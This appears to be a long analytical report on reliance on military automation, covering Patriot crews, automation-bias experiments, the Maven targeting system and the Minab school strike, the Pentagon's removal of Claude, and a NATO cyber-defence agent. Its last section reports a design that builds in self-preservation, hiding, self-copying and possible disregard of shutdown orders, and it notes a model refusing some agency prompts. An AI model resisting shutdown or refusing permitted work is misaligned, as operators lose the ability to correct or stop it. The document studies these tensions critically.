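The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the crews' predicament twenty years earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can, she argued, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This makes the remaining job harder in several ways:

- An expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice. Something has usually gone wrong by then, which calls for more skill than normal.
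- People need time to understand what is happening. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. The Patriot crew had one minute.
- Even highly motivated people cannot watch a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping.
- If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, people cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

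Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had nevertheless reduced operator training after 1991.

The Patriot case fits Bainbridge's points about time and attention better than her point about fading skills. Nobody seems to have measured whether the crews had become worse at identifying aircraft, and some may never have learned to do it well, since the Army's own inquiry criticised their training for its "rote drills". Her remedies are also hard to apply. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or else having them practise on simulators, but warned that nobody can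 simulate an unknown fault. In Kuwait, Raytheon's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce even the known false tracks for practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigations can't establish how often people defer to a machine when it is wrong, because they mostly cover cases that ended badly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft's features.

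In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, that is a reason to doubt the value of a short introductory course for operators. People who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got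 none right. These figures include people who sensibly corrected a wrong answer on good advice, so they measure reliance rather than bias.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) isolated the harm more clearly by making the advice random. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission and tried to remember whether an image had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time. When a robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. The robot's introduction had warned them that it could be wrong, but they never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was random.

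Soldiers may do better than the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found that their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public. However, the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, in conditions very different from a night shift in a control station. The paper also cites a review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

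### Could crews have managed without the automation?

One argument for automation is that crews working by hand would have missed incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The software could also identify missiles that did not need to be intercepted. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews left six more Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land.

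Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that Iraq's ballistic missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot could not cope with the country's low-flying cruise missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that people cannot manage a ballistic missile engagement manually and that a large salvo would overwhelm them. Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

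Patriot does have to respond quickly to ballistic missiles, but that doesn't justify the way the Army used it. Tighter classification criteria, a full set of IFF codes and a working link to headquarters would have made the Tornado's loss less likely without slowing the response to a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

After White's death, the Air Force took the cruder step of forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask, so in Hawley's view the order put Patriot out of action. The troops had no other defence that could do the same job. Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles in that campaign, so nobody found out what harm the order might have done.

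## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a program that helps people turn intelligence into air strikes. People involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry have told reporters that some staff trusted Maven too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to judge a moving object on a radar screen, but the officers who chose fixed sites to attack in Iran could in principle have spent weeks checking each one.

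### From data to a strike

Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have computers search drone video, because the military's cameras recorded more than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describe roughly this sequence:

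1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications, documents and other data on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.
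3. Users ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and Maven ranks them by strategic importance.
4. For each target, the program proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, taking account of distance, fuel and the time they need to strike.
5. A person picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Maven goes through the damage reports afterwards and produces a new list, all within minutes.

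Large language models, added to the system in late 2024, summarise documents and let analysts ask questions in plain English. Anthropic's Claude was doing this work when the war began, although the Pentagon had already ordered its removal.

A naval base or barracks usually gets onto the target list more slowly. Former military leaders explained the normal practice to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Analysts select these "deliberate" targets in advance from satellite images and other intelligence. Central Command keeps them on a list built up over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A computer compares old and new images only if someone notices something odd and asks for the comparison.

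### How far Maven counts as a goal-driven agent

Maven is partly goal-driven. When it ranks missile batteries by importance, or aircraft by how soon they could strike, it compares options against an aim that someone has set, as a satnav compares routes. It is also adaptive in a limited sense, because its lists change as damage reports arrive. But a person has to order the strike, so Maven affects the battlefield only through people who accept its proposals.

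Some newer parts of Maven are closer to the language-model agents described earlier. Palantir's Agent Studio, for example, gives Maven's users assistants that can use an organisation's data and tools. According to Albergotti, Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning, and perhaps to make some targeting decisions. Nothing published about the Iran war suggests that Maven pursued an aim of its own or resisted correction, so the Minab strike is evidence about dependence, not about Omohundro's drives.

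### How heavily the US military relies on Maven

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that the number was about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The military struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

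What Maven has replaced is a better sign of dependence than these numbers. Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people with Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the Army lost Maven, it would need nearly 2,000 more trained people to keep that one cell working at the same pace by the old methods. It is unclear whether the older systems could return to service, or how quickly.

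The old methods were wasteful. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven could in theory have given them much more time to think about each target, but in Iran the military seems to have used most of the time saved to strike more targets. CSIS writes that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the targets were wrong.

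### The strike on 28 February

The American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials. Amnesty International (2026) cites the provincial governor's statement that the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school came an hour later. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) summarises Amnesty's study of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016.

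The error was in the choice of building, as a stray missile is unlikely. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons that did not malfunction. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found the school building was the intended point of impact.

Sources differ on the death toll. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156. Iranian state media gave 168, and some press reports go up to 175. The figure of 157 is probably the most reliable because the mission and Airwars both reached it, though they may have used some of the same information.

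President Trump initially blamed Iran and suggested that it might have Tomahawk cruise missiles. No US official has offered evidence that it does. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the explosion "correlated" with a US attack. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

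### Old records and missing reviewers

There is broad agreement that American records about the building were out of date. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times reports that the images in use were seven years old.

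Newer information was easy to find. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, describes how visible the school was online. Albergotti notes that it also appeared in Iranian business listings. Anyone who searched for the site by name or location would have had a fair chance of learning that it was a school.

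Officials told CNN that senior commanders ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets was out of date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The officials said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike.

The Pentagon had also cut staff who might have objected. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. ProPublica links the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to make "lethality" a top priority. The corresponding team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. No civilian-harm specialist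 assessed the Minab site before the attack. A specialist might also have missed the school, but checking who was inside the building would have been part of the job.

### What Maven contributed

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, is the main source for the claim that Maven played a part. It relies on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation as reporting that the military's records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Work on the lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven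 ordered or carried out the strike.

In March, Albergotti's sources instead blamed the people who build target lists. They thought the base had probably been on Central Command's list since long before the war, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare old and new images and search far more public information than analysts can. Officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was probably not the cause.

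The two accounts differ less than they seem to. People could have put the wrong entry on the list years earlier, and Maven could then have moved it up the list for the first day without anyone checking it properly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI probably did not create the bad intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. The evidence for this view is still thin. Several earlier, unhurried reviews had missed the school, so a slower process without Maven might also have failed.

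Palantir has said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The first part of that defence is reasonable, since the military owned the database. But according to Erfan, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If that is right, they were relying on a safeguard that the supplier did not think it was providing. Users would find this hard to notice, because the screen looks the same whether the system has checked for stale data and found none or never checks at all.

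The UN mission's report, also from September, found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately, according to Reuters' account in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be a separate reason for the strike, or the old military label could have made the report about the commander easier to believe. The mission relied partly on others for the explanation that outdated intelligence played a role, which a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, attributes to "credible civil society organizations".

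The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It judged that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. This is a weaker accusation than one of deliberately attacking children. Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. That could be true even if the mission is right, since recklessness does not require anyone to have known what the building was. The White House and the State Department rejected the report without offering their own explanation of the strike.

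The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, but an official told CNN that the inquiry needed more time because the mistakes went back years. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

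CNN also found that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that analysts carry out after almost any noteworthy strike. Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, even though officers still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them.

### Human approval at 340 targets a day

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. His assessment fits everything known about how Maven works. It also fits the claim that staff relied on Maven too much, because a person can make the final decision and still add very little to it.

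The rate of strikes suggests how little or how much time people had to review each target. Hitting 13,000 targets in 38 days meant about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day it was one every 86 seconds. If 20 people, the size of the cell in the Army exercises, had each worked an eight-hour shift every day and only reviewed targets, they could have spent about 28 minutes of one person's time on each target on an average day, and under ten minutes on the first. There may have been many more reviewers, and they could have checked many of the first day's targets well in advance. But Erfan writes that the order for an assault this large came only in the last days of February, which left staff much less time to finalise the list than in past conflicts.

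Even ten minutes would have been enough to search the internet, but not to compare a decade of satellite images, find out why two databases disagreed and get a reply from the analyst who wrote the 2019 note. The pace probably matters most for doubtful cases like this one, which need far more than the average time. In the example above, a reviewer who spent four hours on one building would use up the time meant for about eight targets on an average day, or 25 on the first day.

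A small error rate also produces many errors when the list is this long. If 99.9% of the 13,000 targets had been correct, 13 would still have been wrong. At 99%, 130 would have been wrong. These percentages are only illustrations, as nobody outside the military can calculate the real rate, but an accuracy that sounds excellent may not be acceptable for a campaign of this size. Albergotti argues that automation allows more strikes and so could produce many deadly errors even if it made each strike more accurate.

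More time would not have helped a reviewer who looked only at Maven, because the reviewer would have seen the same military label that the system used in recommending the strike. Similarly, Patriot batteries with the same design fault gave matching reports of a missile that did not exist. Human approval is a real check only if the reviewer can consult information that the recommendation did not depend on, has time to do so, and can take a target off the list without proving that it is civilian. Without those conditions, approval can become "a mere formality", in the words of Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare.

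### More AI checks after the strike

Central Command has since required staff to do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information, which could have exposed the error in Minab.

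These changes probably make another strike like this one less likely. Comparing thousands of old entries with recent images and websites is tedious work that people do badly and software can do quickly. But the changes are also likely to deepen dependence on Maven. Suppose that reviewers working alone catch 80 of every 100 outdated entries, and that the new software catches 90. If the reviewers then stop looking, 10 errors get through instead of 20, so the change seems successful. But if the software check fails, or someone feeds it false information, all 100 get through. As Bainbridge warned, the reviewers would by then be out of practice.

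The new check is also part of the platform that proposes the targets, so the two may share blind spots. A separate team with its own sources and the authority to remove a target would be more independent. The Pentagon had such people, but two officials told The Intercept in July that the civilian protection centre still had nine staff.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases, and Pentagon officials say it does not select or remove targets on its own. These limits are sensible, since software that could rewrite the records might spread its own mistakes through them, but they mean a person has to act on every warning. If an analyst sees a flag in Maven but nobody corrects the database, the next planner may start from the same wrong entry. Linking the tool that held the 2019 note to the target database, and making someone responsible for resolving conflicts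 between them, would help even when Maven is not working.

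## The Pentagon's reliance on one AI model, and its removal

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. US Central Command still used Anthropic's Claude in the first strikes. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that Claude was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. The case is a useful test of dependence because the Pentagon had to remove a machine that was still working, whereas organisations usually learn how much they depend on a machine when it breaks. However, much of the evidence comes from officials with an interest in making the switch look easy.

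### How Claude became the only model

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to get onto the military's classified networks. It did so through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running there until early 2026.

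*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products.

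Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson quotes. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, said that adding language models to Maven increased the number of targets a day fivefold. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft experiments on automation bias, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of other software and had no connection to weapons. The case is therefore evidence about depending on a model that people consult, and only indirect evidence about agents that act by themselves.

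### The dispute over two restrictions

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new general-purpose AI service for the whole department. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

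Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said these limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

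The Pentagon held that the law, and officials answerable to the president, should decide how the military uses its tools. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted its spokesman Sean Parnell as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do with Claude than about who should have the final say. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If the process would have worked that way, a commander had good reason to object to making such a call during an operation.

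Michael also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. In the California case, however, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model running on the military's systems. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case instead on its distrust of the company.

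The worry that a supplier could disrupt operations without meaning to is harder to dismiss than the worry about sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But a supplier's choices before delivery can cause problems even if it has no access afterwards. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage. Any sole supplier poses the same risk, whatever its politics.

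### The designation and the deadline

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

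Trump's order came the next afternoon and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as indispensable. The California judge took this as a sign that the security fears were not genuine. It is also a sign that the Pentagon depended on the company. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which a department with a ready fallback would not have needed.

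### What stopped and what carried on

Civilian agencies gave up Claude much faster than the military did. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. Some work did stop. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", three days after the president had ordered them to stop using the product. This review would have been more useful before the department adopted Claude.

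Claude was hard to remove from the classified networks mainly because of what people had built around it. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, but staff had to disconnect each integration separately. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

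People also had to change their habits. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which prompts go badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, so that automation bias might briefly get worse. The heaviest users would be most exposed because they had built the most elaborate routines. This worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have published measurements of the effect.

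### How long the removal took

In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported users' estimate that the replacement could take a year and a half. The Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that it would not use Claude in its version of Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On 8 June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

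On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If both men are right, the removal ended between those two dates, about seven months after Trump's order.

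The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven in late September, about two weeks after Michael said the move was long finished. Both accounts could be partly true if other models had taken over most of Maven's work while some tools still used Claude. The difference matters because people were using Maven to choose targets. If the BBC's sources are right, the most consequential use of Claude was among the last to end, and the official in charge either did not know this or did not say so. Sankar's statement does not settle the matter because he gave no date for the replacement.

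The claim of "no operational impact" is also hard to check. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar said in the same interview that the ability to switch models had been driving the company's commercial growth. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither man gave error rates for the models.

The withdrawal shows that the users' estimate of 18 months was too pessimistic, and that the Pentagon could replace a deeply embedded model in well under a year. But Claude kept running while engineers prepared its successors, so the withdrawal tested replacement under much easier conditions than the CrowdStrike outage, in which customers lost their machines overnight. If someone had found a dangerous flaw in Claude on the first day of the war, Central Command would have had to choose between using the model anyway and going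 back to slower methods.

The break with Anthropic was also incomplete. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around that time. An organisation that wants the best available model may end up using a supplier it has banned.

### GenAI.mil

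The Pentagon could come to depend on GenAI.mil, where the dispute began, much more broadly than on Maven. It opened the platform in December 2025, initially with Google's Gemini, to roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, though the number who rely on it may be smaller. ChatGPT and Grok became available on the platform in the summer of 2026.

Officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously in September differed about how useful GenAI.mil was. One said that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the platform's restrictions, saying it could not work inside an email inbox or let the official build agents. In July the Pentagon had started teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so the ability to do so may depend on where one works. The restrictions are frustrating, but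 they also limit how much work would stop if the service went down.

Another official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make people learn a new skill, which is reasonable. But after a few years of following it, an office may have nobody who has recently done the work without AI. Also requiring staff to do an occasional piece of work by hand would take little effort.

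### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, the district court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

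The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during a war. At a hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September they formed the majority in a 2–1 decision for the Pentagon, holding that it was Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

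Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials argued in a supporting brief that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

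### Whether several models solve the problem

Michael told reporters in September that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He gave the example of a supplier that falls behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can run on its own computers. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were also calling small start-ups they had previously ignored.

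Having several suppliers reduces supplier risk. If one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or objects to a use, the Pentagon can move to another that has already passed the security reviews. Some risk remains, because suppliers can come to share an objection. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and then, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance similar to those Anthropic had wanted.

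Using several models removes only part of the separate risk of common-cause failure, because they still run on the same platform and read the same databases. A wrong entry like the one for the school in Minab would mislead ChatGPT as easily as Claude. The models may also share weaknesses, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. The leaks in Anthropic's tests, for example, involved models from more than one developer. The judges' complaint about unpredictable black boxes applies equally to Claude's replacements.

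A second model helps much less if it shares many of the first model's mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10 of every 100 outdated target records. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same record only about once in 100. If half of each model's mistakes come from something they share, such as a bad source, both will miss about 5 in 100.

Even that benefit depends on putting the same record through both models. Sankar said that people building AI applications pick which model to use, so a given task may well go through only one, with the others as backups. A backup is useful if staff have practised with it recently and know its particular faults, which takes more effort with four models than with one. If the shared platform goes down, the backups won't help, and the Pentagon would need people who can still do the work without the models.

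## Software agents that defend computer networks

Most security software monitors a computer, raises alarms and blocks programs it identifies as harmful, but leaves the rest of the response to people. Between 2016 and 2020, a NATO research group designed an agent that would also fight an intruder and repair the damage, without human approval if necessary. Its designers accept that it may damage the computers it protects.

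### The NATO design

The group, chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, started from a scenario in which a military vehicle has malware (hostile software) on one or more of its computers. Specialists elsewhere cannot help because the enemy is jamming the radio or the vehicle is keeping radio silence. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) considers it unrealistic to expect soldiers nearby to have the skill or time to remove the malware.

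Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes what the agent would do. If malware had reached the vehicle's navigation computer, the process might look like this:

1. **Sensing.** The agent collects data such as log files, network traffic and hardware readings.
2. **Diagnosis.** It compares the data with patterns it already holds and finds, say, an unknown program altering the maps.
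3. **Prediction.** It estimates what the malware will do next if nothing stops it.
4. **Planning.** It draws up several responses, compares their risks and benefits, and picks one. If there is no time for this, it applies simple fixed rules.
5. **Action.** It stops processes, deletes or reinstalls software, or cuts connections, and changes the plan if a step fails.
6. **Learning.** It uses the results to improve its later choices.

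The agent could also work with friendly agents on other computers, when it can contact them without revealing itself to the malware.

This agent would be both goal-driven and adaptive, whereas Patriot and Maven had these traits only in part or not at all. It might even modify its own goals over time, according to *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a workshop the group held in Prague.

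The workshop report also suggests an order for making decisions. The agent first looks for a familiar pattern, then tries to learn from the current situation, and only then asks a person. If it has no link to a person, or no time, it skips that step, searches a few moves ahead, and finally falls back on a preset fail-safe such as doing nothing or shutting down. Since the group designed the agent for vehicles that are out of contact, it would probably often skip asking a person.

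In 2018 Kott wrote that AI could not yet run a network-defence agent on a real battlefield. A later prototype, built from open-source parts, carried out a small part of the full design by responding to a reported attack with a defensive action.

### Self-preservation on purpose

Malware built to expect a defensive agent will try to destroy that agent. Kott therefore makes self-preservation one of the agent's key responsibilities, and wants it to hide itself and its actions through camouflage and deception. The designers are deliberately asking for the drive to self-protection that Omohundro predicted machines would acquire without anyone intending it. The agent could also move or copy itself to another computer, though only in exceptional conditions and within a friendly network.

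Kott also requires the agent to report to its operators when it can, never to deceive them, and in extreme cases to destroy itself. These requirements are hard to combine with self-preservation. In the group's scenario, malware may be forging messages from headquarters, and a shutdown order is an obvious choice. The malware can easily get rid of an agent that obeys every such order, but if the agent ignores orders that look suspicious, its owners may be unable to stop it when it goes wrong.

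Digital signatures would help the agent recognise genuine orders, as long as nobody steals the key. A physical switch on the vehicle would probably be safer, because malware can't reach it. The agent must also stay hidden from malware on the same machine, but the owners' technicians need to be able to find it when they look into a slow computer.

### The harm of doing nothing

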